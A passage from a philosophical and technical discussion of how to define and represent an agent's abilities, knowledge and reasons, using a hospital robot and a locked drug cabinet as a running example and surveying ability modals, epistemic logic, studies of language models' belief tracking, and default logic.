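Chisholm later revised the definition to require that nothing be causally sufficient for the agent not to make the attempt. Whenever a deterministic machine doesn't attempt something, something is causally sufficient for that, so this condition would remove every option but one from the robot's list. Kittle argues that the condition is also too weak in an indeterministic world. In his example, Kasumi has a 0.01% chance of getting a phone call telling her that she has won a car in a draw she doesn't know she entered, but the call never comes. Nothing made it impossible for her to claim the prize, and she would have got it if she had tried, yet claiming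 it was hardly in her power.

The conditional can also be false when someone has the ability. A skilled golfer who tries an easy shot and misses was still able to make it. A healthy man can breathe normally for the next five minutes, but if he tried to, he would concentrate on his breathing and disrupt it.

### Separating the attempt from the result

Mandelkern and colleagues keep the conditional but let the agent get the result by trying to do something else. On their act conditional analysis, S can φ if and only if there is some practically available action A such that S would φ if S tried to do A. The healthy man would breathe normally if he tried to work on a paper. The golfer whose ball a gust of wind blew off course would have made the shot if he had aimed to the right of a certain tree. Larry cannot take the candy because taking it is not practically available to him.

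The definition depends mostly on what counts as "practically available". As a rule of thumb, an action is available if the agent could reasonably decide on it as a way to reach or avoid the goal in question, which requires knowing that it would have that result. In one of Mandelkern and colleagues' examples, Lizzie faces 100 buttons, one of which wins a prize, and she doesn't know which. She can press button 7, but it isn't clearly true that she can win, even if 7 is the winning button. A bystander who knows that 7 wins may still say that she can win, because she just has to press it. They call these the subjective and objective readings of "can". A robot with no code in memory can open the cabinet only on the objective reading.

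This analysis also covers a use of "can't" that no cut could capture. John tells a friend that he isn't able to come to dinner because he is going to a movie. He would succeed if he tried to come, but he has decided against it and does not treat it as available. If the friend replies, "Of course you're able to come, you can just skip the movie," dinner is back among the actions under discussion and the friend is right. "I can't open it, she isn't authorised" could work the same way, with a rule in place of a decision.

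The card case is harder for the analysis. Drawing a card at random is available to Kenny, and in the closest world where he draws one, it is either red or black. So the analysis implies that, on any single occasion, either he can draw a red card or he can draw a black one. Mandelkern and colleagues accept this but reply that neither half of this disjunction is determinately true. In *Ability Modals and Homogeneity*, Kendrick (2025) objects that the analysis turns "S is able to φ or S is able not to φ" into a logical truth. His counterexample is a compulsive gambler who cannot help betting on the next card and has no control over its colour. It sounds wrong to say that the gambler is either able to draw a red card or able not to.

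### What the analysis takes for granted

Kittle changes Larry's case so that Larry doesn't know he has the phobia. He can now deliberate sensibly and decide in favour of taking a piece, but he still can't try. Kearl and Wallace (2024), in *Agentive Modals and Agentive Modality*, use a similar case, in which a well-meaning therapist has misled the patient about her condition. In both cases, only the objective reading gives the right answer, because the phobia is among the facts of the situation whether or not the agent knows about it.

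Kearl and Wallace think that the objective reading succeeds by assuming part of what it should explain. A basic action is one that an agent performs without having to do anything else first. The golfer can make the shot because he can aim to the right of the tree, and he can do that because he can try to. The analysis does not explain what it is to be able to try. They find the same gap in a posthumously published proposal by David Lewis, on which S is able to φ if some basic action would amount to φ-ing and there is no obstacle to it. An obstacle is something that would prevent the action even if things were slightly different.

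Kittle argues that these analyses are circular. In them, trying to do something is the action itself under another description, not a separate event that comes before it. An adequate account of what an agent can try to do would therefore already be an account of what it can do, and the conditional would be superfluous. Mandelkern and colleagues say they are clarifying ability claims, not reducing them to something else, but Kittle replies that this doesn't remove the dilemma.

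The circle is easier to break for a robot. Kittle allows that an analysis in terms of choosing can escape it, because choosing is a particular kind of act that can have its own analysis. If the robot has a planner that sends commands to a motor controller, "tries to do A" can mean "the planner sends command A", which is a separate event from the arm's movement. The builder lists the commands that can get past any filter and derives the robot's other abilities from that list. Kearl and Wallace are still right that this doesn't explain how the planner can send a command that it is never going to send. The cut stipulates that it can, which is enough for engineering but would beg the question against an incompatibilist.

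Kittle also objects to how Mandelkern and colleagues explain general abilities, such as being able to make great ratatouille. They appeal to what the agent can do on enough occasions when conditions are normal. Kittle imagines Mary, who can memorise a shuffled pack of cards only while heavy metal is playing, and Marty, who needs classical music. Nobody could say which conditions are normal for memorising cards. People also ask about abilities in abnormal conditions, as when an officer asks whether a bridge can hold a company marching in step. A specification such as "the robot can open cabinets" is therefore incomplete until somebody adds the conditions.

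### Does success show ability?

Kenny took the lucky bullseye to refute the principle that success entails ability. Boylan, in *Does Success Entail Ability?*, agrees that the principle is false but thinks Kenny's opponents have two good points. Once the dart is in the bullseye, "I hit it on that throw, so I was able to hit it on that throw" seems like a sound argument. And before the throw, "I can't hit it, but I will" sounds absurd. In classical logic, "can't implies won't" is equivalent to "success implies ability," so anyone who accepts one must accept the other.

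Boylan's counterexample to the principle that success entails ability is a darts player who never misses the board but often hits the bottom half when aiming for the top, and the top half when aiming for the bottom. He is certain to hit one of the halves, so the principle implies that either he can hit the top half or he can hit the bottom half. But he seems able to do neither. Boylan then divides the board into a million numbered regions. The principle now implies that there is a particular tiny region the player can hit, which is not believable given how badly he aims.

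Boylan keeps both of the opponents' points by giving up the assumption that every ability claim is already true or false. "S can φ" is true if some available action settles that S will φ, false if every available action settles that S won't, and indeterminate otherwise. Before the throw, it is indeterminate whether the player can hit the top half. If he hits it, that settles the matter, and it becomes true that he was able to. "He can't" is true only if every available action rules out success, so it implies "he won't".

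Like stit logic, this account needs an unsettled future, which Boylan represents by worlds that match ours up to now but can differ afterward. If those worlds must also share our laws, and the laws are deterministic, only our own world qualifies. A builder could instead use worlds that match what the robot has recorded so far.

Mandelkern (2024), in *Chance, Ability, and Control*, now defends the principle that Boylan rejects, at least for agents who try and succeed. Susie hits the bullseye about once in a thousand throws, and he asks what the chance is that she will be able to hit it at 3 pm. The obvious answer is 0.1%, but if ability required control, the answer should be zero, because everyone knows she has none. In his examples, the chance that someone can do something is never lower than the chance that they do it, as we would expect if success entails ability. His evidence is his own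 judgement and some informal polling, so it is suggestive but hardly decisive. Kendrick doubts the argument from past success because "was able to" in English often just means "managed to".

In *Ability as Dependence Modality*, Santorio returns to plain possibility but adds a presupposition that whether S φ's depends on features of S, given the laws of nature and some background facts. In his example, a magician will guide a mediocre player's dart to the target whatever the player does. The player cannot miss, yet it sounds wrong to say that he is able to hit the target, since nothing about him makes a difference. "Not able" carries the same presupposition, so when the presupposition fails, neither "able" nor "not able" is appropriate.

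Santorio's account doesn't require an agent, so it also applies to an algorithm that is able to approximate the solutions of some equations. It implies that the robot can't make the night shift begin. The account has to limit the background facts, because in a deterministic world enough of them would determine the outcome of every throw.

Willer's account is closer to Brown's. "Can" requires an available action that brings about the result, and an action is available only if the agent understands well enough how to achieve it. Anyone can pick a raffle ticket, for example, but nobody can just pick a winning one. Willer gives separate rules for accepting and rejecting a sentence so that "can't" is strong enough. Kendrick compares "can" with plural nouns. "The professors went to lunch" means that all of them went, and "the professors didn't go to lunch" means that none did. If half of them went,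 neither sentence sounds right. On this view, saying that an agent can do something means that the agent can guarantee it, while saying that the agent can't means that it couldn't happen even by a fluke.

The table compares the accounts on four of the cases, assuming for the two conditional analyses that there is always a single closest world.

| Account | Avoids saying "she can" before a lucky throw | Allows "can draw red or black" without either alone | Makes "can't" imply "won't" | Denies that Larry can take the candy |
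|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain possibility | No | No | Yes | If his phobia is one of the fixed facts |
| Brown and stit logic | Yes | Yes | No | If the available actions exclude it |
| Simple conditional | Yes | Yes | Only if the agent tries | No |
| Act conditional (Mandelkern and colleagues) | Yes | Not on a single occasion | If the action actually taken counts as available | Yes, on the objective reading |
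| Boylan | Yes | Yes | Yes | If no open future includes it |
| Santorio | Yes | Yes | Yes | If his phobia is one of the fixed facts |
| Willer | Yes | Yes | Yes | If the available actions exclude it |

### Which "can" the robot should use

The act conditional analysis fits planning best, with the planner's commands as the things the robot can try. Brown's account is too strict. If the arm drops one vial in fifty, no action guarantees the delivery of a vial, so the robot "can't" fetch one, and a planner that used this account would never send the robot to try. The planner's list of options should contain commands, not results. Without the code, the robot has 1,000 commands like "enter these three digits", each with a one in a thousand chance of opening the cabinet. It can make three different guesses before the keypad locks, which gives it a 0.3% chance. "Enter the right code" is not on the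 list, so the planner never has to decide whether the robot can do it. The planner needs only the probability of each result, and people seem to think about Susie's throw in the same way.

English uses "can" both to guarantee that a robot is able to do something and, negated, to guarantee that it is not, but a specification should use a different operator for each. If the hospital wants an assurance that the robot can stop its arm within a second whatever the nurse does, Brown's "can" is the right operator, or its counterpart in coalition logic if the nurse has to help. If the hospital wants an assurance that the robot cannot open the cabinet without authorisation, denying Brown's "can" is too weak. It would mean only that the robot has no sure way of opening the cabinet, which is true even of a robot with three free guesses, one of which might be right. The hospital should instead deny plain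 possibility, by requiring that no sequence of commands the robot can send opens the cabinet in any state the ward might be in.

Boylan's account suits reports about the past. If the log records that the robot guessed 417 and the cabinet opened, then the robot was able to open the cabinet on that occasion. We can't infer from this whether it can open the next cabinet, since even Mandelkern agrees that one success does not establish a general ability. When the log records a failure, the objective reading of the act conditional is more useful, because it depends on whether some other command would have worked. If the robot pressed the left button with the lamp out and locked the compartment, it was able in this sense to open the compartment by pressing the right button. That is worth recording if the same button tends to be live every Monday. But to judge whether the robot chose badly, a reviewer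 needs the subjective reading, since with the lamp out the robot could not tell which button was live.

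## Representing what the agent knows and knows how to do

Logicians usually represent what an agent knows by the possible worlds it can't rule out. They build this representation from pairs of situations the agent can't tell apart. With the lamp burnt out, for example, the robot can't tell a morning when the left button is live from a morning when the right one is.

### Worlds the robot cannot rule out

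Suppose the robot has never seen the code. As far as it knows, any entry from 000 to 999 could open the cabinet, so it considers 1,000 worlds possible. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Logic* describes the standard model, in which an agent a knows that p, written K(a, p), if p is true in every world that a considers possible given its current information. The robot knows that the cabinet has a three-digit code, because that is true in all 1,000 worlds, but it doesn't know that the code is 417, because that is true in only one. If the nurse reveals that the first digit is 4, only 100 worlds remain possible.

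The order of the symbols makes a large difference:

- K(robot, ∃x (x opens the cabinet)) means that the robot knows that some entry opens the cabinet.
- ∃x K(robot, x opens the cabinet) means that there is some entry that the robot knows to be the right one.

A robot without the code knows that some entry works but does not know which one. The computer scientist Robert Moore (1985), in *Knowledge Representation and Natural-Language Semantics*, illustrates the difference with a sentence adapted from the philosopher W. V. Quine, "Ralph knows that someone is a spy". Like most of us, Ralph probably knows that there are spies but does not know that any particular person is one.

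Moore picks out the principles about knowledge that matter for planning:

- Truth: K(a, p) → p. Whatever an agent knows is true.
- Positive introspection: K(a, p) → K(a, K(a, p)). An agent that knows something knows that it knows it.
- Distribution: (K(a, p) ∧ K(a, p → q)) → K(a, q). An agent draws the conclusions that its knowledge supports.
- Common knowledge of the axioms: everyone knows these principles and those of ordinary logic, everyone knows that everyone knows them, and so on.

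The truth axiom holds if the actual world is always among those the agent considers possible. Moore needs the introspection axiom for plans with several steps. Suppose the robot must know both the code and whether the nurse is authorised before it acts. It already knows the code and can find out about the nurse by asking. To conclude that asking is enough, it must work out that it will still know the code afterwards, which requires knowing that it knows the code now.

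Moore rejects negative introspection, ¬K(a, p) → K(a, ¬K(a, p)), which would make every agent aware of its own ignorance. Someone who wrongly believes p doesn't know p, but is unlikely to know that he doesn't. Moore's 1977 axioms, which course notes from the University at Buffalo (2003) reproduce, still implied negative introspection. They made "possible for all the agent knows" an equivalence relation, which sorts the worlds into groups whose members the agent can't tell apart. This is a good model of a robot with no false beliefs. But a robot that misread the code as 471 doesn't know the code, doesn't know that it doesn't, and so sees no reason to ask anyone.

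### Knowing every consequence

If q follows logically from p, then q is true in every world where p is true. So on the standard model, an agent that knows p also knows q, however long the proof. Suppose a note on the cabinet gives the code as 3 × 139. On that model, the robot knows that the code is 417 as soon as it reads the note, before it multiplies anything. It would know the code just as quickly if the note defined it by the factors of a 600-digit number, even if factoring that number would take the robot years.

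Logicians call an agent logically omniscient if it knows every consequence of its information. Assuming this of a deliberating machine overstates what it knows and also eliminates most of its deliberation, which consists largely of working out consequences. If such a machine knew its own program, it would also know what it was about to do.

Moore accepts omniscience as an idealisation, like the frictionless case in physics. When we reason about other people, he suggests, we assume that they can draw any inference we can draw ourselves, and we take this back if we learn otherwise. Halpern and Pucella (2007), in *Dealing With Logical Omniscience*, compare four ways of removing the idealisation:

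- The syntactic approach simply lists the sentences an agent knows, and the list need not contain their consequences.
- The awareness approach keeps the possible worlds but counts only those truths that the agent is aware of.
- Algorithmic knowledge credits an agent with what its own algorithm can work out.
- The impossible-worlds approach adds worlds in which the laws of logic fail, so that even a logical truth can be false somewhere the agent considers possible.

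Halpern and Pucella show that the four can describe the same states of knowledge in some settings but not in others, especially when probabilities are involved. Philosophers have tried subtler remedies. Jago (2006), in *Hintikka and Cresswell on Logical Omniscience*, argues that both remedies proposed by Jaakko Hintikka, the pioneer of this logic, fail. Jago also argues that the logician M. J. Cresswell's remedy, once amended, turns back into a list of sentences.

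A list of sentences is a reasonable way to represent what a robot knows. Moore's colleague Kurt Konolige modelled a believer as a set of initial beliefs plus a deduction process that derives some, but not necessarily all, of their consequences. A robot's builder has written both parts. On this model the robot knows that the code is 417 once it has done the multiplication, which seems right. (If the process is a search for proofs in a formal system, then by Löb's theorem the robot cannot prove in general that whatever it can prove is true.) The drawback is that nobody can tell what the robot knows without running or analysing the process. Moore's working assumption is more practical for the nurse, whose deduction process nobody wrote.

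### Mike's telephone number

Ordinary logic lets us replace any term with another that stands for the same thing. McCarthy (1979), in *First Order Theories of Individual Concepts and Propositions*, shows how this fails for knowledge. Suppose Pat knows Mike's telephone number, and Mary has the same number. If Pat dials Mike's number, Pat also dials Mary's. But it doesn't follow that Pat knows Mary's number, since Pat may not know that it is the same as Mike's.

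McCarthy and Hayes had run into this problem in 1969. They wanted a general function for a person's idea of something, so that "p's idea of q's number = q's number" would mean that p knows the number. But if q's number is 321-7580, replacing equals with equals gives "p's idea of 321-7580 = 321-7580", which is true of anyone who understands the numeral. Instead they used separate functions for a person's idea of a combination and a person's idea of a telephone number, which they admitted was ad hoc.

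McCarthy's later solution leaves the logic alone and adds concepts to the objects it describes. He writes concepts with capital letters. So telephone(mike) is a number, while Telephone(Mike) is the concept of Mike's number, and the function denot takes a concept to the thing it is a concept of. Know(Pat, X) is the proposition that Pat knows the value of the concept X, and putting "true" in front asserts it. The facts of the example are then

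1. true Know(Pat, Telephone(Mike))
2. denot(Telephone(Mary)) = denot(Telephone(Mike))

Line 2 equates two numbers. It doesn't equate two concepts, so we cannot use it to replace Telephone(Mike) in line 1. Dialling is different because people dial numbers and not concepts. From dial(pat, telephone(mike)) and telephone(mary) = telephone(mike), we get dial(pat, telephone(mary)) by ordinary substitution. To conclude that Pat knows Mary's number, we also need

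3. true K(Pat, Equal(Telephone(Mary), Telephone(Mike)))

which means that Pat knows that the two numbers are the same, together with suitable axioms about knowledge. A slide from the University at Buffalo's *McCarthy's Telephone Number Problem* gets the same effect in code by declaring some relations "transparent". If a relation is transparent, equals may replace equals inside it. The program declares this of Dial and leaves Know out.

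McCarthy needs both Know and K because knowing what something is differs from knowing that something is so. He connects them with a definition: P knows what X is if there is some constant A such that P knows that X equals A. For the cabinet's code, the constants are three-digit strings. The robot may know that the code is the number on a card in the ward sister's desk and still not know what the code is, since "the number on the card" is not a constant. McCarthy says this works for numbers but grants that it isn't obvious how to treat knowing who a person is. For example, it is unclear whether the robot knows who the nurse is if it can recognise her face but doesn't have her staff number.

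The notation also covers knowledge about other people's knowledge, which the robot needs to recognize that asking someone could help. K(Robot, Know(Nurse, Code(Cabinet))) can be true while Know(Robot, Code(Cabinet)) is false, meaning the robot knows that the nurse knows the code but does not know the code. If we replace the outer K with Know, the robot knows only *whether* the nurse knows the code.

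The possible-worlds approach also handles the telephone example. "The code" refers to different digits in different worlds, while "417" refers to the same digits in all of them. An agent knows what the code is if it is the same in every world the agent considers possible. McCarthy's approach doesn't imply that agents are omniscient, but it settles much less. He leaves open what a concept is and whether "not not Q" is the same proposition as Q.

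### Knowing which action to take

Most planning programs of the time treated an agent as able to achieve P if it was physically able to perform an action that would achieve P. On that assumption, anybody can open any safe by dialling its combination. Moore's main thesis is that, to act, an agent needs to know only which action to take. "Enter the cabinet's code" describes pressing 4, 1 and 7, but a robot without the code doesn't know that. It can carry out "Press 4, 1, 7" without learning anything more, because that instruction describes the same act in every possible world.

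The same problem arises with actions that don't involve codes. A robot told to move "my favorite block back to its original position" may not know which block or position is meant. One general principle covers every action, so the builder doesn't have to list the knowledge each one requires. The principle also implies that a robot with no code in memory can't open the cabinet, which separating the robot's planner from its arm couldn't establish by itself.

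Moore's definition of "can" looks like this, where Res(e, P) means that P is true after the event e, Do(a, A) is the event of a doing A, and "x; A′" means doing x and then A′:

CAN(a, A, P) if and only if either

- ∃x K(a, x = A ∧ Res(Do(a, A), P)), or
- ∃A′ ∃x K(a, Do(a, (x; A′)) = Do(a, A) ∧ Res(Do(a, x), CAN(a, A′, P))).

To be able to achieve P by doing A, the agent must either know which action A is and that A will achieve P, or know how to start A and that after starting it will be able to finish. Without the second possibility, an agent would have to know every step before taking any of them. Suppose the robot plans to open the cabinet by asking the nurse for the code and then entering it. It doesn't yet know which keys it will press, but it knows how to ask. If it also knows that she will tell it the code, it knows that it will then know which keys to press, so it can open the cabinet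 by this plan. If she might refuse, the definition doesn't imply that the robot can open the cabinet this way.

The definition depends on a rule for how actions change knowledge. After an action, the worlds an agent considers possible are the results of performing that action in the worlds it considered possible before. If the agent also observes whether Q is true, it keeps only the worlds that agree with the actual one about Q. Moore uses this rule to derive that a person can learn from litmus paper whether a solution is acid only if he knows what colour the paper is now, that the test has taken place, and how the colour depends on the acidity.

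Entering a wrong code at the keypad is a test of this kind. If the robot enters 123 and the cabinet stays shut, 999 worlds remain, provided the robot registers what it entered and knows that the right code would have opened the cabinet.

Moore treats every event as deterministic and attributes all uncertainty to the agent's ignorance of which situation it is in. He argues that it makes no practical difference whether we say that an action has several possible outcomes or that it has one outcome and nobody knows enough to say which. His approach suits a deterministic robot well, because several worlds are possible as far as the robot knows, even if the laws of nature allow only one. But the definition still requires certainty, so, like Brown's account, it is too strict for a robot whose arm sometimes drops a vial.

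### The same act in worlds that look the same

Logicians who study games put a similar requirement on strategies. Let σ be a strategy that assigns an action σ(q) to each state q, and let q ~ q′ mean that the agent can't tell q from q′. In the definition that *Pretty Good Strategies and Where to Find Them* (2023) uses, σ is uniform if

q ~ q′ implies σ(q) = σ(q′).

The strategy "enter whichever code is right" assigns a different action to each of the 1,000 states of the keypad. The robot can't tell those states apart, so the strategy isn't uniform and the robot can't follow it.

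Uniformity alone doesn't solve the problem. "Enter 417" is uniform because it assigns the same action to every state, and it happens to work. If a definition requires only a uniform strategy that succeeds from the actual state, it again implies that the robot can open the cabinet without knowing the code. *Playing to Learn, or to Keep Secret* (2023) uses a logic in which the strategy must also succeed from every state the agent considers possible. "Enter 417" fails this requirement because it succeeds from only one of the 1,000 states.

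*Dealing with imperfect information in Strategy Logic* (2019) distinguishes three standards. The basic one requires only that some uniform strategy would succeed. The *de dicto* standard also requires the agent to know that some strategy would succeed, though it may not know which. The *de re* standard requires a particular strategy that the agent knows would succeed. Here is how the robot does in four versions of the example, all with the code 417 and the power on.

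| What the robot has | Some uniform strategy works | It knows that one does (*de dicto*) | It knows of one that it works (*de re*) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The code | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| The code, but it thinks the power may be off | Yes | No | No |
| No code, three tries | Yes | Yes | No |
| No code, unlimited tries | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The robot's 0.3% chance with three tries comes from ruling out one world at a time. Its opening guess is right in 1 world out of 1,000. If that fails, 999 worlds are left and the next guess is right in one of them, and then there are 998. The chance of success is

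1/1000 + (999/1000 × 1/999) + (998/1000 × 1/998) = 3/1000.

The choice of guesses doesn't matter as long as they differ. In the other 997 worlds, the keypad ends up locked.

If the keypad never locks, the robot can try every code in order from 000 and is certain to open the cabinet within 1,000 entries. It also counts as able to open the cabinet under Moore's definition. After 999 failures only one code is left, so the robot knows the code and can enter it. One step earlier, it knows that its next entry will either open the cabinet or leave only one possible code, and the same reasoning applies to each earlier step. So the robot knows how to open the cabinet before it knows the code. With a lockout, it has the same skills and knowledge of keypads, but too few attempts to be sure of finding the code.

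The search also needs memory. The strategies in *Pretty Good Strategies and Where to Find Them* are memoryless, meaning the agent does the same thing every time it reaches a given state. If nothing in the robot's state recorded its earlier entries, it would keep entering 000 forever. A builder who uses these definitions must include a counter in the state.

A builder will probably write a strategy as rules whose conditions refer to what the agent knows, such as "if you know the code, enter it" and "if you don't, ask the nurse". This is easier than writing a table with an entry for every state of the world. *Representing Strategies* (2016) proves that if an agent knows that its rules always give it something to do, and that it will be able to follow them, then by following them it behaves exactly as some uniform strategy prescribes. In a real program, however, the condition "if you know the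 code" can only test what is in memory, so the robot that misread the code passes the test and enters 471.

In *Ability and Possibility*, Wolfgang Schwarz finds a similar division in the ordinary English "can", arguing that statements about ability are systematically ambiguous. On the effective reading, an agent can do something if the relevant facts are compatible with its doing it, even by accident, while the transparent reading requires more. The robot without the code might guess 417, so it has the effective ability to open the cabinet, but it lacks the transparent ability.

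We saw that Kenny's pack of cards is a problem for any account on which "can" means truth in some accessible world. Schwarz keeps possible worlds but lets the context restrict what counts as performing the act in them. Drawing a card at random can count as drawing a red or black one on request without counting as drawing a red one on request, even if the card is red. So if an agent can, in the transparent sense, draw a red or black card, it doesn't have to follow that it can draw a red one or that it can draw a black one. This seems a reasonable solution, though it depends mostly on how we decide what counts as performing the act.

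Schwarz gives the stronger notion a central role in normative contexts. It would be unfair to criticise the robot for leaving a patient without a drug just because it was able to press 4, 1 and 7. An engineer checking whether the cabinet is secure needs the weaker notion, because a thief could open the cabinet by accident.

### When a machine counts as believing something

So far the builder has decided what the robot knows by writing sentences into its memory. If somebody else built the machine, or it learned its own internal states, we need a reason to call a state a belief. In 1969, McCarthy and Hayes tentatively proposed a way to decide. Let B(s, w) be true if we are to regard the machine as believing the proposition w when it is in state s. We can then ask whether the beliefs that B assigns are consistent and correct, whether new ones arise as logical consequences of old ones, whether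 true propositions about the machine's surroundings cause it to believe them, and whether it does what it believes it should do. If some B passes all these tests, McCarthy and Hayes would feel "fully entitled" to call it a reasonable notion of belief. They also ask whether the machine communicates its beliefs and whether it has correct beliefs about them.

No belief can pass or fail the tests on its own. Suppose a register in the robot holds the digits 417. We could choose a B on which this means that the code is 417, or one on which it means that the ward has 417 beds, and either would fit that one state. To choose between them, we have to look at how the digits got there and what the robot does with them. It enters them at keypads and doesn't use them to order bedding, which favors the first reading. McCarthy and Hayes conclude that one has to validate the system of ascribed beliefs as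 a whole.

McCarthy (2006), in *The Philosophy of AI and the AI of Philosophy*, allows even a thermostat two possible beliefs, that the room is too hot and that it is too cold, and compares this with including 0 and 1 among the numbers. Some philosophers object that only something with a large set of mental qualities can have beliefs. McCarthy replies that a designer needs to treat such qualities one at a time, and that "x believes y" is an approximate notion that has no exact definition but can be precise enough in a particular context. This is probably enough for the cabinet robot, since people on the ward can find out that it has the wrong code without a theory of belief.

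### Language models and other people's beliefs

Large language models are a harder case because nobody wrote their beliefs into them as sentences, so researchers have to test them from outside. In *Belief in the Machine*, Suzgun, Gur and colleagues (2024) criticized earlier work for concentrating on complex abilities and overlooking whether models can tell fact, belief and knowledge apart. Their benchmark, KaBLE, includes prompts of the form "I believe that X. Do I believe that X?" The right answer is yes whether or not X is true.

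Suzgun and colleagues later tested 24 models on 13,000 questions. According to Nature Asia's *Language models cannot reliably distinguish belief from knowledge and fact* (2025), models released from May 2024 onwards were on average 34.3% less likely to acknowledge a user's false belief than a true one, compared with 38.6% for older models. The models tended to correct the user instead. They did much better with other people's beliefs ("Mary believes that…"), where the newer models lost only 1.6% in accuracy when the belief was false and the older ones 15.5%. The newer models judged about 91% of both true and false statements correctly, so ignorance of the facts doesn't explain the failures.

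A follow-up study suggests that when models are asked whether a user holds an attitude, they mostly judge whether the attitude is correct. In *Whether LLMs Can Navigate Beliefs and Facts Depends on How You Phrase It*, Nguyen and Salim (2026) gave ten open-weight models 500 true and 500 false statements, each with 18 different expressions in place of "believe". They measured how much more often a model confirmed the user's attitude when the statement was true than when it was false. The gap was 28 percentage points for "I believe" and 50 for "I vaguely remember". For "I seriously doubt", it was minus 14, so the models confirmed doubts more often when the statement was false. The five largest models did well with "I am 80% confident", but their accuracy fell by 18 to 48 points when users were 100% confident of something false.

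Nguyen and Salim then had another language model sort a sample of the written reasoning by its main strategy. In 43% of cases, the model had checked whether X was true. On false statements, these answers were right 25% of the time and the rest 76%. That is only a correlation, so they also changed the instructions. For four verbs of belief, the average accuracy on false statements was

- 48.3% with the plain question,
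- 37.2% with an instruction to check the facts,
- 80.7% with an instruction not to.

One added sentence couldn't have had this effect if the models were unable to represent the user's belief. In the notation of this section, they mistakenly move from "the user believes that p" to p. McCarthy's separation of concepts from things prevents this error by design, whereas a language model has to avoid it each time. Even with the best instruction, about one answer in five was still wrong. Nguyen and Salim did not test the leading closed models, and every conversation was a single turn.

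If the nurse at the cabinet says she believes the code is 471, a robot that knows it is 417 should record both the correct code and her belief. If it records only the correct code, it loses its reason to warn her before she uses up the three tries.

### Predicting one's own success

A robot that uses a language model as its planner also needs to know what it can do itself. One can test this by asking it to predict, before it tries something, whether it will succeed. In 2022 Saurav Kadavath and colleagues at Anthropic trained models to estimate the probability that they would know the answer to a question, without first proposing an answer. The estimates were good on the kinds of question used in training and carried over in part to new kinds, though they were less reliable there. They also rose when the prompt contained a text with relevant information. The robot's estimate for the cabinet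 should likewise rise, from 0.3% to nearly 100%, when it reads the code.

Such estimates should be calibrated, so that the model succeeds on about 70% of the tasks to which it gives a 70% chance. They should also distinguish the tasks it will complete from those it won't. A robot that succeeds at 70% of its errands and predicts a 70% chance of success for each is perfectly calibrated, but its predictions don't help decide which errands to hand to the nurse.

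An agent can also judge more easily whether it can answer a question than whether it can finish a long task. If an errand has 20 steps and the robot gets each one right 95% of the time, independently of the others, it completes the errand only 36% of the time. A planner could therefore judge each step correctly and still greatly overestimate its chance of completing the errand if it doesn't multiply the probabilities of the steps.

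## Representing the agent's reasons

A robot that has the code and knows how to enter it must still weigh the nurse's request against the standing rule. To represent such considerations, a builder first needs a definition of "reason", because people use the word for at least three things.

### What "reason" can mean

A normative reason is a consideration that counts for or against an action. A motivating reason is the consideration the agent acts on. An explanatory reason is whatever explains the behaviour, including causes the agent never thought about. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* illustrates these with Othello, who kills Desdemona because Iago has persuaded him that she is unfaithful. She is faithful, so nothing counts in favour of killing her. Othello's motivating reason is her supposed infidelity, and the explanatory reason is the fact that he believes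 she is unfaithful.

A robot can make the same kind of mistake. Suppose the nurse is authorised, but dirt on its badge reader makes the robot record that she isn't, so it leaves the cabinet shut. Its motivating reason is that she lacks authorisation, which is false. The dirt helps to explain why the robot acted on that reason. If a broken cable had kept the arm still, there would be an explanation but no motivating reason. As the philosopher Derek Parfit points out, we can also have a normative reason that doesn't motivate us, because we don't know about it.

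Philosophers disagree about whether a mistaken agent has a normative reason. In a case from Bernard Williams, a man orders a gin and tonic and gets a glass of petrol that looks the same. Objectivists think he has no reason to drink it, while perspectivists think he has one, given what he reasonably believes. *Acting for the Right Reasons* (Baum, Dargasz and colleagues, 2024) names both standards, calling an action internally justified if the reasons the agent has favour it on balance, and externally justified if the reasons there actually are do so. The robot with the dirty badge reader is justified internally but not externally. An engineer can check internal justification from the robot's records, but checking external justification also requires the facts about the ward.

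### What a single number hides

We supposed earlier that the robot scored asking the nurse at 8 and entering 417 at 5. The 5 might be 9 for relieving the patient minus 4 for breaking the standing rule, or it might be 5 for relieving the patient, with no weight on the rule. Robots built in these two ways would have the same scores, and both would ask the nurse. But if the hospital abolished the rule, the first robot would score entering 417 at 9 and enter it, while the second would still ask the nurse.

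In *The Logic of Reasons*, Nair and Horty (2014) observe that the ordinary concept of a reason plays no part in standard decision theory, which ranks actions by the probabilities and utilities of their outcomes. The number a robot uses to rank an action therefore doesn't show which considerations the robot took into account, or what it would do if one of them disappeared. The problem is worse for reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error to maximise a numerical reward. In *Metanormative Theory for RL-Based Moral Agents*, Knoks and Slavkovik (2026) say that such an agent can justify its decisions only with the uninformative "it maximized the reward".

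A decision theorist could reply that the robot should store the 9 and the −4 separately and add them when it needs a total. This would help, but addition assumes that each consideration contributes the same amount whatever else is true. In Nair and Horty's counterexamples, some reasons remove or weaken others. If Eric tells you that Tweety is a bird, you have a reason to believe it. If you then learn that Eric can't tell birds from other things, you lose that reason without gaining a reason to think that Tweety isn't a bird. A sufficiently complicated utility function could give the right totals in such cases, but it wouldn't record why they were right.

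### Horty's defaults

In *Reasons as Defaults* (2012), the philosopher John Horty borrows a logic that computer scientists developed for rules with exceptions. A default X → Y allows an agent to conclude Y from X unless something interferes. "Birds fly" is a default, and "penguins don't fly" is a stronger one. A theory consists of a set W of facts, a set D of defaults, and an ordering on D in which δ < δ′ means that δ′ has priority over δ.

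The logic has to pick out which defaults the agent should rely on. Horty calls any subset S of the defaults a scenario. In Horty's slides *Developing Default Logic as a Theory of Reasons*, a default δ is, relative to S,

- triggered if W and the conclusions of S together imply its premise;
- conflicted if W and the conclusions of S together imply the negation of its conclusion;
- defeated if some triggered default with higher priority has a conclusion that contradicts its own;
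- binding if it is triggered and neither conflicted nor defeated.

A scenario is stable if it contains exactly the defaults that are binding relative to it. The proper scenarios, those an ideal reasoner could settle on, are the stable ones that also meet a further condition ruling out circular support such as A → A. Horty identifies reasons with the premises of triggered defaults.

### What the robot ought to do

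Let N mean that the nurse has asked for the drug, U that she has no authorisation, and O that the robot opens the cabinet. Her request gives the default δ₁: N → O, and the standing rule gives δ₂: U → ¬O.

If N is the only fact, δ₁ is triggered and nothing opposes it. The only proper scenario is {δ₁}, so the robot ought to open the cabinet.

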